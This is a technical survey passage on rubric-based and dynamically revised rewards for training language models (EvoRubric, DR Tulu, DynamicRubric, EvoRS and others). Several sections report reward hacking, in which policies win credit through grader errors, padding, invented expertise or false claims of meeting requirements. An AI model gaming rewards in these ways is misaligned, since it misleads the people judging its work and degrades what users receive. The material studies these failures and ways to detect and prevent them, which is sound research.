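The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Moonshot extended its judges from conversation to programming, web search and the creation of documents and other artefacts. Moonshot used these judges in addition to rule-based rewards, with several alternative rubrics to make it harder for the model to exploit any one of them. The report's description of the judges does not specify whether Moonshot updated them during training.

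It does disclose a scoring rule that changes on a schedule. Moonshot had found that models trained under a strict length limit often failed to use more tokens when later allowed to. Its new method, Toggle, alternates between two phases. In the first phase, a correct solution scores 0 if it exceeds an extra token limit for that problem, but only when the policy already solves the problem often enough. In the second, the extra limit does not apply. For example, if the limit is 4,000 tokens and the policy passes the accuracy threshold, a correct 5,000-token solution scores 0 in the first phase and 1 in the second. The limit is based on the lengths of correct solutions at the start of training and then stays fixed.

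When Moonshot applied Toggle to an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, output became 25% to 30% shorter with almost no effect on performance. Moonshot reports no comparison with a constant limit, so the benefit of alternating is uncertain.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek stopped using reward models that output only a number. For tasks that are hard to check, the policy grades answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as write. The judge is therefore dynamic, since both roles use the same parameters. The researchers credit this arrangement with robust scoring from only a small set of human annotations, but their account of the training does not compare it with a frozen judge or the older kind of reward model.

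The final stage of DeepSeek-V4's training has a fixed target. DeepSeek first trains more than ten specialist models, for areas such as mathematics and programming, and then merges them into one by distillation, which trains a student model to imitate its teachers. The student writes its own answers, and training minimises

w₁ · KL(π ‖ π₁) + w₂ · KL(π ‖ π₂) + …

where π is the student, π₁, π₂ and so on are the specialists, and the weights w reflect their importance. The answers are fresh, but the specialists have finished training and no longer change. This stage replaced one in which DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. With a single teacher, the loss reaches zero when the student matches it exactly, so the student has no incentive to go further, unlike a policy chasing a reward model's score. It would, however, also copy any bad habit that the specialist had learned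 from its judge.

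## Rubrics rewritten as the policy improves: DR Tulu and EvoRubric

The Kimi K2 and DeepSeekMath-V2 reports describe judges that change during training while their written criteria stay the same. Other researchers have instead frozen the judge and had a language model write new criteria as the policy improved.

### How a rubric becomes a reward, and how it runs out

With a rubric reward, a language model called the grader checks an answer against each criterion, and a formula turns the results into one number. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey, trace the idea to marking schemes in education. Most of the methods below use yes-or-no criteria, with positive weights for good features and negative weights for errors:

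reward = (total weight of the criteria that the answer meets) / (total of the positive weights)

*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about storing insulin. The rubric awards 10 points for the right temperature and shelf life and 7 for advice to avoid heat and sunlight. It deducts 10 for the false claim that insulin can be frozen. An answer that meets both positive criteria scores 17/17, or 1. An answer that meets only the first scores 0.59, and one that meets both but adds the false claim scores 0.41.

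If the policy improves until all eight of its answers to this question score 1, every GRPO advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the rubric on this prompt. Adding a valid criterion that only two of the eight answers meet, such as mentioning that some long-acting insulins keep for 56 days instead of 28, makes the advantages nonzero again. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The two answers that pass get advantages of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or 1.73, and the other six get −0.58.

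Because GRPO removes the scale of the scores, these advantages would be the same whether the new criterion was worth 1 point or 10. A mistaken criterion that two answers met would produce the same advantages, 1.73 and −0.58. Adding a criterion to a saturated rubric restores the training signal, but the whole update then depends on that newest and least tested criterion.

Saturation is common in practice. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* reports that, while an 8-billion-parameter model trained, all the answers in a group received exactly the same reward in 27% to 32% of groups up to step 800 and in 44% at step 1,000. This happened even though the rubric writer was retrained regularly, in fixed-length phases that alternated with policy training.

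A rubric can also fail by leaving something out. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, where the only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. An answer that adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide gets the same full marks as one that adds an irrelevant detail about solubility.

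They treat true quality as a weighted sum of criteria and prove that the error in the policy's update is at most a constant times the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a criterion that belongs in the true list lowers this limit. The proof does not cover adding a wrong criterion, which would add an error of its own.

### New criteria from an outside model

Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI started from human-written rubrics and added criteria at every training step. For each prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini compared eight answers from the current policy with eight from a control model, which was either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. o3-mini then wrote new criteria for the differences that the rubric did not cover, about eight per prompt after duplicates were removed. The table shows win rates for a 7-billion-parameter policy.

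| Training reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Fixed human-written criteria | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| Plus criteria from pairs (starting model as control) | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| Plus criteria from pairs (previous policy as control) | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

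The new criteria raised the AlpacaEval win rate by about eight points over the fixed rubric, but by only two to four points after correcting for length. Comparing pairs of answers also worked better than reading answers one at a time, but the single answers all came from the starting model, not the current policy. The gain could therefore have come from the comparison, the fresher answers, or both.

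*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applied changing rubrics to deep research, in which a model searches the web and writes a long report with citations. It trained an 8-billion-parameter policy first by imitation and then with GRPO. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each prompt from search results, and those criteria stayed in use throughout. At each training step, GPT-4.1 also read the policy's current answers and searches and wrote new criteria. Some rewarded strengths or facts not yet in the rubric, while others penalised bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look accurate.

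The pool of added criteria would otherwise grow without limit, so the researchers pruned it after each step. They dropped any criterion on which all the answers scored the same, ranked the rest by the standard deviation of their scores, and kept the highest-ranked. This ranking favours criteria that split the answers evenly. A yes-or-no criterion that four of eight answers meet has a standard deviation of 0.50, compared with 0.33 for one that marks down a single answer for a serious error. Pruning can also remove a criterion that is still useful as a safeguard. Once no answer copies its sources, all the answers score the same on the criterion against copying, so it is dropped, and GPT-4.1 has to write it again if copying returns.

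Reinforcement learning raised the policy's average on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above the 64.9 of OpenAI's much more expensive Deep Research system. Changing the rubric accounts for only a small part of this gain. When the researchers trained with the initial search-based criteria alone, the average was at most about two points lower, though the gap widened during training. The researchers ran no control in which GPT-4.1 wrote as many extra criteria before training began, so some of the gap may come from having more criteria.

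The information used to write the criteria mattered about as much. In a separate test of fixed rubrics over 500 steps, criteria written from search results led to an average score of 56.7, compared with 55.6 for criteria written without a search and 54.8 for one general prompt. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result from medicine. On HealthBench, a test with criteria written by physicians, a policy trained on rubrics written with reference answers scored 35.9, compared with 32.0 for one trained on rubrics written without them.

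A stronger outside model could also be passing on its knowledge through the criteria. To test this, Shao, Asai and colleagues replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model the policy was built from. After 1,000 steps, the policy had gained 4.4 points instead of 5.7, so most of the improvement did not require a stronger model.

### EvoRubric: one model writes the answers and the criteria

EvoRubric, developed at Alibaba, trains the policy to write criteria as well as answers. Each question has a base rubric that never changes and a memory of up to ten added criteria. Training on a question works as follows:

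1. The policy writes eight answers.
2. Under a different prompt, the same model reads those answers and the existing criteria, and writes four sets of new criteria.
3. A frozen copy of the initial policy screens each new criterion and rejects those that are false, impossible to check, trivial or repetitive.
4. A frozen grader, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, applies the remaining criteria to all eight answers.
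5. GRPO updates the shared model on both tasks, using separate advantages for the answers and the criteria.

An answer's reward is its score on the base rubric plus its score on the added criteria, minus a penalty if the answer is very long. The score on the added criteria gives equal weight to the remembered criteria and the new ones.

The reward for a set of criteria has three main parts: the share of its criteria that pass screening, the share that separate the eight answers, and the set's agreement with the other sets. Agreement is the correlation between the set's scores for the answers and the other sets' average scores. For example, if there were only four answers, and one set scored them 1, 0, 0 and 1 while the others averaged 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, the correlation would be 0.93. If a fifth of the set's criteria had failed screening, the method would multiply this by 0.8 and credit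 the set with 0.74. A set that ranked the answers the opposite way would get nothing for agreement. Only the set with the highest agreement can add criteria to the memory.

As in CREAM, agreement alone is a weak check because it cannot reveal a shared mistake, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish correctness. The frozen screener is more stable because training does not change it, but it has the same knowledge as the initial policy and can miss errors that the policy has had from the start.

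The researchers trained models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters on medical, writing and science questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in training, graded the results on five benchmarks. The table gives averages across the five benchmarks, using three training runs for each trained method.

| Training | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.30 | 54.53 |
| Fixed rubric | 52.90 | 59.05 |
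| Changing rubric, untrained writer | 53.19 | 59.07 |
| EvoRubric | 56.28 | 61.13 |

Training with any rubric raised scores by more than four points. Using an untrained model of the same size to write new criteria added only 0.29 points over the fixed rubric at 8B and 0.02 at 14B. Scores on single benchmarks typically varied by more than that between training runs. EvoRubric added 3.38 points over the fixed rubric at 8B and 2.08 at 14B, so the benefit of new criteria depended on how the method produced and selected them.

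Tests on two medical benchmarks show which parts mattered. All of these versions started from the 8B model.

| Version | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 38.89 | 52.95 | 45.9 |
| Changing rubric, untrained writer | 39.53 | 51.73 | 45.6 |
| Changing rubric, GPT-4.1 as writer | 42.25 | 52.92 | 47.6 |
| EvoRubric without training the writer | 41.58 | 49.93 | 45.8 |
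| EvoRubric without screening | 43.13 | 47.81 | 45.5 |
| EvoRubric without the agreement reward | 40.80 | 50.16 | 45.5 |
| EvoRubric without the separation reward | 38.92 | 51.11 | 45.0 |
| EvoRubric without memory | 42.26 | 52.41 | 47.3 |
| EvoRubric | 45.13 | 53.75 | 49.4 |

If the writer isn't trained, the average falls to the level of the fixed rubric, even though the method still screens, stores and selects new criteria. Removing the screening lowers it just as much. The agreement and separation rewards are equally necessary because they determine what the writer learns. Using GPT-4.1 as the writer beat the fixed rubric by 1.7 points, close to the gain of up to two points in the DR Tulu experiment.

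Screening reduced the share of invalid criteria in an audit where three annotators checked the criteria in memory for 20 medical questions. After the fourth pass through the data, 5% of the criteria were invalid with screening, up from 1% after the first pass. Without screening, the invalid share rose from 12% to 39%, including 16% that conflicted with medical facts. The screener agreed with the annotators only about 79% of the time, so a longer run might accumulate many more errors.

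Replacing the model's criteria with expert-written ones in a fixed rubric achieved nearly half of EvoRubric's gain on HealthBench. Training on the fixed expert rubric scored 41.83, compared with 38.89 for the fixed model-written rubric and 45.13 for EvoRubric. EvoRubric scored 44.64 when it started from the expert criteria, so it did not need them.

The improvement was smaller in human evaluation than on the benchmarks. In a blind comparison on 50 medical questions, annotators preferred EvoRubric's answer overall in 42% of cases and the untrained writer's in 28%, with the rest tied. Against the version with GPT-4.1, the split was 48% to 38%. With only 50 questions, either result could be due to chance. EvoRubric's answers were clearly more concise and relevant but not clearly more accurate, and they were more often the less complete of the two.

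### Three other ways to train the rubric writer

A rubric writer rewarded only for separating answers can learn to write criteria that favor the worse ones. In the example with eight answers, reversing the new criterion would give six passes and two fails. The standard deviation would still be 0.433, but the two better answers would get −1.73 and the others 0.58. Three other methods from 2026 differ mainly in how they prevent this and when they update the writer.

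*EvoRubrics*, a separate project from *EvoRubric*, describes its method as adversarial. The model that writes the rubrics gets a higher reward when its criteria expose differences among the policy's latest answers, and both models update at every step. Three other rewards restrain the rubric writer by favoring criteria that cover varied topics, resemble a rubric written in advance, and help the policy revise its answers to score higher on that rubric.

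With a trained rubric writer, a 4-billion-parameter policy raised its share of available points on the hard part of HealthBench from 22.5% to 36.6%, compared with 27.8% for training on the advance rubrics alone. A frozen writer also beat the advance rubrics but fell short of the trained one. When the researchers removed the advance rubrics from the writer's reward, the policy still reached 34.0% on HealthBench. But it scored only 41.7% on a second medical benchmark, down from 56.0% before training, and got worse at general conversation and following instructions. Without the advance rubrics as a check, the changing rubric therefore trained a policy that did well mainly on the benchmark closest to its training data.

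The researchers ran each experiment once and used the same judge for training and testing, so these numbers are less reliable than EvoRubric's. They also tested Rezaei and colleagues' method. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, it did slightly worse than the advance rubrics on HealthBench but better on the other three benchmarks. With the smaller policy, it earned only 8.0% of the available HealthBench points, compared with 27.8% for the advance rubrics, so its success may depend heavily on the setting.

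*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), from Tsinghua University and Tencent's WeChat, treats the problem as optimisation at two levels. Each round first trains the writer on the current policy's answers, then trains the policy with the writer fixed. The writer's separation reward depends on p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that meet a criterion. This value is 0.19 whether two or six of eight answers pass, so it doesn't show whether the criterion favours the better answers. The researchers therefore also give the writer a higher reward if its criteria correctly rank seven other answers to the same prompt, which the writer does not see and whose ranking is already known.

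The researchers also ran the control that was missing from the Cooper experiments. After one round, they continued training one copy of the writer on the original policy's answers and another on the new policy's answers. Training on the new answers produced a better evaluator, while further training on the old ones could produce a worse one, so more training does not explain the benefit of fresh answers. The updated writer then improved the policy on all four writing benchmarks, by more than the previous writer did. Both writers were producing new criteria for the current answers, so the larger improvement supports retraining the writer itself.

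Tencent now uses a model trained with DynamicRubric for all AI answers in WeChat Search, which handles tens of millions of such requests a day. In a randomised test, the model increased searches and time spent compared with the previous production model. The researchers give no figures for these increases, and the test did not include a version trained with a fixed rubric.

RACE, the method in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, updates the writer only when too many groups of answers have high and nearly equal scores. Among these groups, it skips those whose answers are almost the same, because no criterion could usefully separate them. From the rest, it saves each group's highest- and lowest-scoring answers, and later rewards the writer for criteria that widen the gap between their scores.

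This means the old rubric still determines which answer the writer learns to prefer. When all eight scores are equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule picks the two answers, so the writer may learn to prefer one of them for no reason. Even so, RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and coding. A method that alternated between the policy and the writer on a fixed schedule averaged 71.3, and a fixed rubric written by GPT-4.1 averaged 71.0, so changing the rubric on a schedule again added very little. With RACE, the share of groups with identical scores stayed at about 24% instead of rising to 44%.

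### How policies exploit rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured two ways a policy can gain rubric points without improving. The grader may credit a criterion the answer does not meet, or the rubric may omit something important. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies on fixed medical and science rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three newer models from different companies checked the results.

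Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of newly credited criteria, those for which the policy had just begun to earn credit, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training reward kept rising. With the strong grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

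The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several requirements and the answer met only some. In 35%, the grader assumed something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. These proportions hardly changed during training or between graders, though the weak grader made about seven times as many errors.

Even with a strong grader, the trained policy's answers did better on the rubrics but were judged worse overall. When the panel used the medical rubrics, it preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without a rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained answers gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual accuracy, 2.9 for conciseness and 1.0 for overall quality.

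The rubrics' contents may explain this. About 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was on errors or things it should leave out. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The evidence is a correlation from one training run per setting, and the panel could have its own biases. If the effect is real, it would also apply to benchmarks such as HealthBench, which score answers against rubrics, so scores there can rise while answers get worse in ways a reader would notice.

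Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect when to stop without consulting a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in context, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training reward did not indicate when to stop.

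Policies find some weaknesses faster than others. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a test environment that plants known biases in a judge, described in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In planted-bias experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, policies began to exploit six of eight biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A developer who revises the rubric once per round could miss the bias exploited soonest until the policy had learned it.

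### Whether new criteria repair the damage

New criteria can fill gaps in a rubric if they cover what an answer should avoid. The DR Tulu criterion against copying does this, and some criteria that o3-mini wrote for Rezaei and colleagues penalised answers that list too much. But a writer that looks for missing strengths may make the imbalance worse. In the insulin example, all four criteria that EvoRubric added reward including something more. EvoRubric's answers were still more concise than those from the untrained writer, which is encouraging, though annotators did not compare them with answers from a model trained on a fixed rubric.

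Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding negative criteria, changing the weights, or updating rubrics during training, but did not test any of these. No one has repeated their measurements to compare a fixed rubric with a changing one, so there is no direct evidence that rewriting criteria reduces this kind of hacking.

Rewriting rubrics helps less when the grader gives credit wrongly. Splitting a criterion with several requirements into separate criteria should prevent some of these errors, because the grader could no longer accept a partial answer as complete. But a grader that credits an answer for claims it doesn't make will probably do the same under new criteria. In that case, the developer needs a better grader, and EvoRubric already used the stronger of the two that Mahmoud tested.

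Some remedies need no new criteria during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that rubric rewards show the same rise and fall as Gao's reward models when tested on unfamiliar tasks. It hides a random part of the rubric at every step so that the policy cannot tailor its answers to one fixed list, but it cannot add a criterion that the rubric never had. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training starts, so the rubric stays static during training.

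## EvoRS: changing the weights and scoring rules as well as the criteria

A rubric reward can change even if its criteria stay the same. Suppose a judge scores answer P at 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for accuracy, and answer Q at 0.6 and 0.9. Which answer gets the higher reward depends on the weight of each criterion.

| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on accuracy | P's total | Q's total | Preferred |
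|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.69 | P |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.78 | Q |

The preference reverses when the weight on helpfulness falls below 4/7 (about 0.57), and a DPO pair made from P and Q would then swap its labels. GRPO removes the scale of the scores, so if P and Q were the only answers in a group, moving the weight from 0.58 to 0.56 would reverse the whole update.

Developers usually choose the weights before training, or change the mix from one version of a model to the next, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. Some methods instead adjust the weights while the policy trains.

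### Weights that move during training

*Safe RLHF* (2023) adjusts the balance between a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for harmful answers, reducing the penalty's weight when the policy meets a safety limit. The researchers compared this with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights overoptimised one objective at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjusted weight.

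With more than two objectives, a method needs a rule for sharing out the weight. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, use the gradient of each objective, which is the direction in parameter space that improves it fastest. At every step they update

new weight of objective i ∝ old weight · exp(c · gᵢ · (g₁ + g₂ + …))

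where gᵢ is the gradient of objective i, the dot between gradients is their inner product, and c sets the speed of the change. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large and points the same way as the others, so that learning it also helps them.

EvoRS trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The weight on conciseness soon fell from a third to about a fifth, and most of the difference went to accuracy, which took longer to learn. With GRPO, the policy averaged 83.6% accuracy and 650 tokens per answer. Policies trained with three fixed sets of weights reached 83.0% to 83.6% accuracy but used 831 to 861 tokens.

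That comparison probably overstates the benefit. Another experiment in the same paper used different training settings, including a constant learning rate, and there a fixed mix reached 83.7% accuracy with 650 tokens. Changing the weights therefore gained about as much as changing the training settings. The methods also helped little with two other 8-billion-parameter models, whose accuracy fell when their answers got shorter.

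Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, reweight the criteria within a rubric and leave the judge and the criteria alone. For each criterion they estimate a saturation S between 0 and 1, which is the average score of the current answers, counting the highest-reward answers most. The new weight is

weight ∝ original weight · (1 − S)²

apart from a small constant. Suppose the original weights are 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for accuracy, and the best answers already average 0.8 and 0.6 on these criteria. The weights become 0.37 and 0.63, and Q overtakes P.

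Across three Qwen models and six benchmarks, the better of two versions of this method beat the best fixed weighting every time, with average gains of 1.4 to 2.5 points for each model. A control experiment suggests that updating the weights helped. On four general benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 48.6 with updated weights and 46.0 when the researchers kept the first set of computed weights throughout. Equal weights gave 46.1, so the formula didn't help without the updates. The trained policy's answers were also about 20% shorter than under equal weights.

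Several other methods from 2026 also shift weight towards whatever the policy has yet to learn:

- *SAW* (2026) weights each reward by the standard deviation of its scores in the current batch divided by their mean.
- *JudgePanel* (2026) sets weights by how far each reward is from a target, and reports better results than with fixed weights.
- *CompoWorld* (2026) favours the rubric items that answers meet least often. Near step 110, its evaluation score was about 0.75, compared with 0.70 without reweighting.

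Giving more weight to failed criteria is risky because a policy also keeps failing criteria that are wrong or impossible to meet. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) limits the damage by sorting criteria into classes such as "must-have" and "nice-to-have". It raises the weights of groups of criteria that the policy fails more often than average, but within bounds that stop a nice-to-have from outweighing a comparable must-have.

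### Why weights are sometimes not enough

Changing the weights cannot correct a judge that gives credit for missing content. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit on a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. To address this, they changed the scoring rule so that the judge separately scores whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content and whether evidence supports it, and only the lowest of the three scores counts.

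The rule for combining scores also matters. Suppose an answer earns 1 point for being correct and 1 point for being short. A quick guess is always short and almost never right, while a full solution is long and right 30% of the time. Guessing then earns about 1 point on average and solving earns 0.3, so training favours guessing. If the brevity reward is cut to 0.2, solving earns more for this policy, but a weaker policy whose full solutions are right only 10% of the time still earns more by guessing.

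Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, observed this kind of failure in Qwen and Llama models. Lowering the weight on the easier reward delayed the collapse in accuracy but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. They instead used a gate, which gives credit for brevity only if the answer is correct. With Qwen3-4B, the gated policy solved 58.1% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 22.0% for a policy trained on the sum of the two rewards. The gated policy's answers were still 44% shorter than those of a policy rewarded only for correctness.

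This gate stays the same throughout training, so a well-chosen static rule can prevent some failures that reweighting cannot. But the gate needs a trustworthy main reward, such as an answer key, which essays and fictional dialogue don't have. A developer also may not know which rule is needed until the policy starts to exploit the reward.

### How EvoRS revises a reward

In *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent looks for better criteria, scoring rules and combining rules during training. *EvoRS* represents the reward as a graph of small steps that run in order. Scoring steps apply criteria to an answer by giving a continuous score, counting the checklist items it passes, or deducting points for faults. Combining steps turn the results into one number.

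The effect of a new criterion on the reward depends on how its score is combined with the others. An essay with invented statistics might score 0.8 on all six criteria of a rubric and 0.1 on a new seventh criterion for factual support. If the reward is the average of all seven scores, it falls only from 0.8 to 0.7. If the reward is the original average multiplied by the score for factual support, it falls to 0.08.

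The researchers found similar differences between scoring rules when they scored real answers. A group of answers with invented facts or expertise averaged 0.96 with a checklist, 0.71 with continuous scoring and 0.42 with deductions for faults.

EvoRS starts with a single continuous scoring step and repeats this cycle:

1. The policy trains for five steps while the graph stays fixed. A frozen 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model does the scoring.
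2. An agent built on GPT-5.4 examines recent answers and the score from each part of the graph, and looks for the cause of any problem.
3. The agent proposes several small revisions, using tools that allow only certain kinds of edit.
4. The current graph and each revised graph score the same recent answers. These come from prompts with low scores, high scores or widely varying scores, plus some chosen at random.
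5. The revision that best corrects the problem takes effect, provided that it preserves the scores of sound answers and still separates answers to the same prompt. If no revision qualifies, or the agent finds no clear problem, the graph stays as it is.

The agent keeps a record of accepted and rejected revisions to guide later proposals. It never scores an answer for training.

During the writing run, the agent added criteria tailored to each prompt at step 5. At step 15 it added a penalty for leftover template text, unsupported detail and padding, and multiplied the rest of the score by it. Later revisions adjusted the penalty, for example to catch unfilled placeholders. Other proposals were rejected because of their replay results. A stricter penalty for padding, proposed at step 50, would have narrowed the differences between answers to the same prompt. A rule against mixing writing systems,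 proposed at step 60, also marked down sound technical prose.

Replaying old answers shows how a revision changes their scores, but not how the policy will respond once it trains against the new graph. Training cannot alter the frozen judge, but the agent controls which criteria the judge applies and how its scores count. Because the process uses no human labels, an error shared by the agent and the judge could pass every check.

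### Results on a 4-billion-parameter model

Li, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 120 steps, separately on 944 writing prompts and 5,000 roleplay prompts. They compared EvoRS with two static rewards, one using a single rubric for the whole task and the other using a rubric for each prompt. They also compared it with two dynamic methods: DR Tulu's, which adds criteria based on current answers, and OpenRS, which writes criteria for each pair of answers. All the methods used the same training data, number of answers and scoring model.

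Three newer language models then judged the trained policies on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, and CoSER, a test of extended roleplay. The table also gives hacking rates, which measure how often the policies used shortcuts that might impress a judge without improving the answer. In writing, these shortcuts include false expertise and statements that the answer meets its own requirements. In roleplay, they are generic drama that pads a turn without moving the scene forward. The writing rate is per answer and the roleplay rate is per turn.

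| Training reward | Writing score | Writing hacking | Roleplay score | Roleplay hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| Fixed rubric for the task | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| DR Tulu's changing criteria | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| OpenRS | 56.4 | 10.1% | 58.6 | 8.8% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

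On writing, EvoRS beat the fixed rubric for each prompt by only 0.45 points, with 502 wins, 463 losses and 29 ties. That split could easily arise by chance. The judges also disagreed about whether training had helped. GPT-5.6-Terra scored EvoRS only 0.2 points above the starting model, and scored both fixed-rubric policies below the starting model.

The hacking rates show a clearer difference in writing. Static training nearly doubled the rate, while EvoRS reduced it slightly. The researchers defined the shortcuts before comparing the methods and hid them from the agent. The model that labelled the answers did not know which method had produced each answer. However, the researchers identified the shortcuts by reading the starting model's answers, so any new kind that emerged during training could have gone uncounted.

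The roleplay gain is much larger. EvoRS beat the fixed rubric for each prompt in 145 of 194 dialogues, and all three judges ranked it first. The apparent damage from static training is less certain because it depends mainly on one judge. GLM-5.2 scored the two fixed-rubric policies about four points below the starting model, while GPT-5.6-Terra scored them almost level with it and DeepSeek-V4-Pro more than a point above it.

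Simple counts of the text, which don't depend on a language model's judgment, support the judges' preference for EvoRS. In its roleplay dialogues, 1.1% of sentences were repeats, compared with 7.0% for the starting model and 15.8% for the model trained with a fixed rubric for each prompt. The EvoRS dialogues were about as long as the starting model's, while the fixed-rubric model's were about 50% longer.

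EvoRS's advantage in roleplay also held for a larger policy, Qwen3-8B, which scored 64.5 before training, 62.0 after training with a fixed rubric for each prompt and 66.4 after training with EvoRS. When the researchers used a different scoring model, with 8 billion parameters, the fixed-rubric policy scored 62.8 and the EvoRS policy scored 65.7.

### Starting with the final reward

EvoRS might have worked only because the agent eventually found a better reward. To test this, the researchers trained a new policy from the first step against the final graph of an EvoRS run. If the final graph were all that mattered, this policy should have done at least as well as the original, since it had the best available reward throughout.

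The control scored 56.3 for writing and 60.6 for roleplay. Both scores are close to those from the ordinary fixed rubrics, and the roleplay score is slightly below the starting model's. The next table compares the control with two other versions of EvoRS, one in which the agent could revise only the criteria and one in which it had to make a change.

| Version | Writing score | Writing hacking | Roleplay score | Roleplay hacking |
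|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |
| Final graph from the start | 56.3 | 5.4% | 60.6 | 7.2% |
| Revising only the criteria | 56.6 | 6.0% | 61.2 | 6.5% |
| No option to reject revisions | 56.8 | 5.4% | 63.9 | 8.0% |

The control is good evidence that, in roleplay, the sequence of revisions mattered as well as the final graph, but it does not show why. Each version of the graph may have suited the policy's faults at the time, while the final version targeted faults that a new policy did not yet have. Another possible reason is that a fixed graph gives the policy 120 steps to exploit the graph's remaining flaws, whereas EvoRS can correct a flaw after five. An experiment could replay the recorded sequence of graphs on a new policy. If that policy did equally well, the agent would not need to tailor its revisions to each policy.

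The final graph reduced hacking in writing to a rate below that of full EvoRS, but the writing score was also lower. Avoiding the listed shortcuts is therefore not enough to produce better writing.

Restricting the agent to changing only the criteria lowered the roleplay score by 4.5 points, nearly as much as using the final graph from the start. Most of the roleplay gain therefore depended on letting the agent change the scoring and combining rules too. The option to change nothing added another 1.8 points.

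Fan and Yoon ran a similar control for MetaRubric, which revises both wording and weights. Retraining a 4-billion-parameter model with the final rubric recovered only 5.0% of the gain on the hard part of HealthBench and 20.7% on a test of reading dental X-rays. The final rubric did no better than a version of the method that kept the initial wording and weights. They trained each version only once, but the result agrees with the EvoRS control.

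*RARE* (2026) tests single revisions more directly. It trained two copies of the policy from the same checkpoint, one with the old rubric and one with the revised rubric, using the same data in the same order. The revised rubric led to better scripts at all three checkpoints tested. This design isolates the immediate effect of a revision, but it does not show whether a long series of revisions keeps helping.

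### How fair the comparison was

The researchers ran the competing methods themselves and had to adapt them. DR Tulu's method, for example, was designed for research reports based on web searches, not for fiction. All the methods used the same training settings, which makes the comparison more even, but a competing method might have done better with settings chosen for it.

EvoRS also used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, to revise its reward, while the other dynamic methods used the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to write new criteria. Some of EvoRS's advantage over them may therefore come from GPT-5.4's knowledge. The comparison with the final graph largely avoids this problem because GPT-5.4 designed that graph too, so it is better evidence for continued revision than EvoRS's lead over the other methods.

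People checked the hacking labels on 60 outputs, and their majority verdict agreed with two of the labelling models about 90% of the time, but they did not rate the quality of the final answers. The researchers report no repeated training runs, so the results do not show how much the scores would vary between runs. Results on writing and roleplay also give little indication of how EvoRS would perform on tasks such as medical advice, where a mistaken criterion could teach the policy something false.

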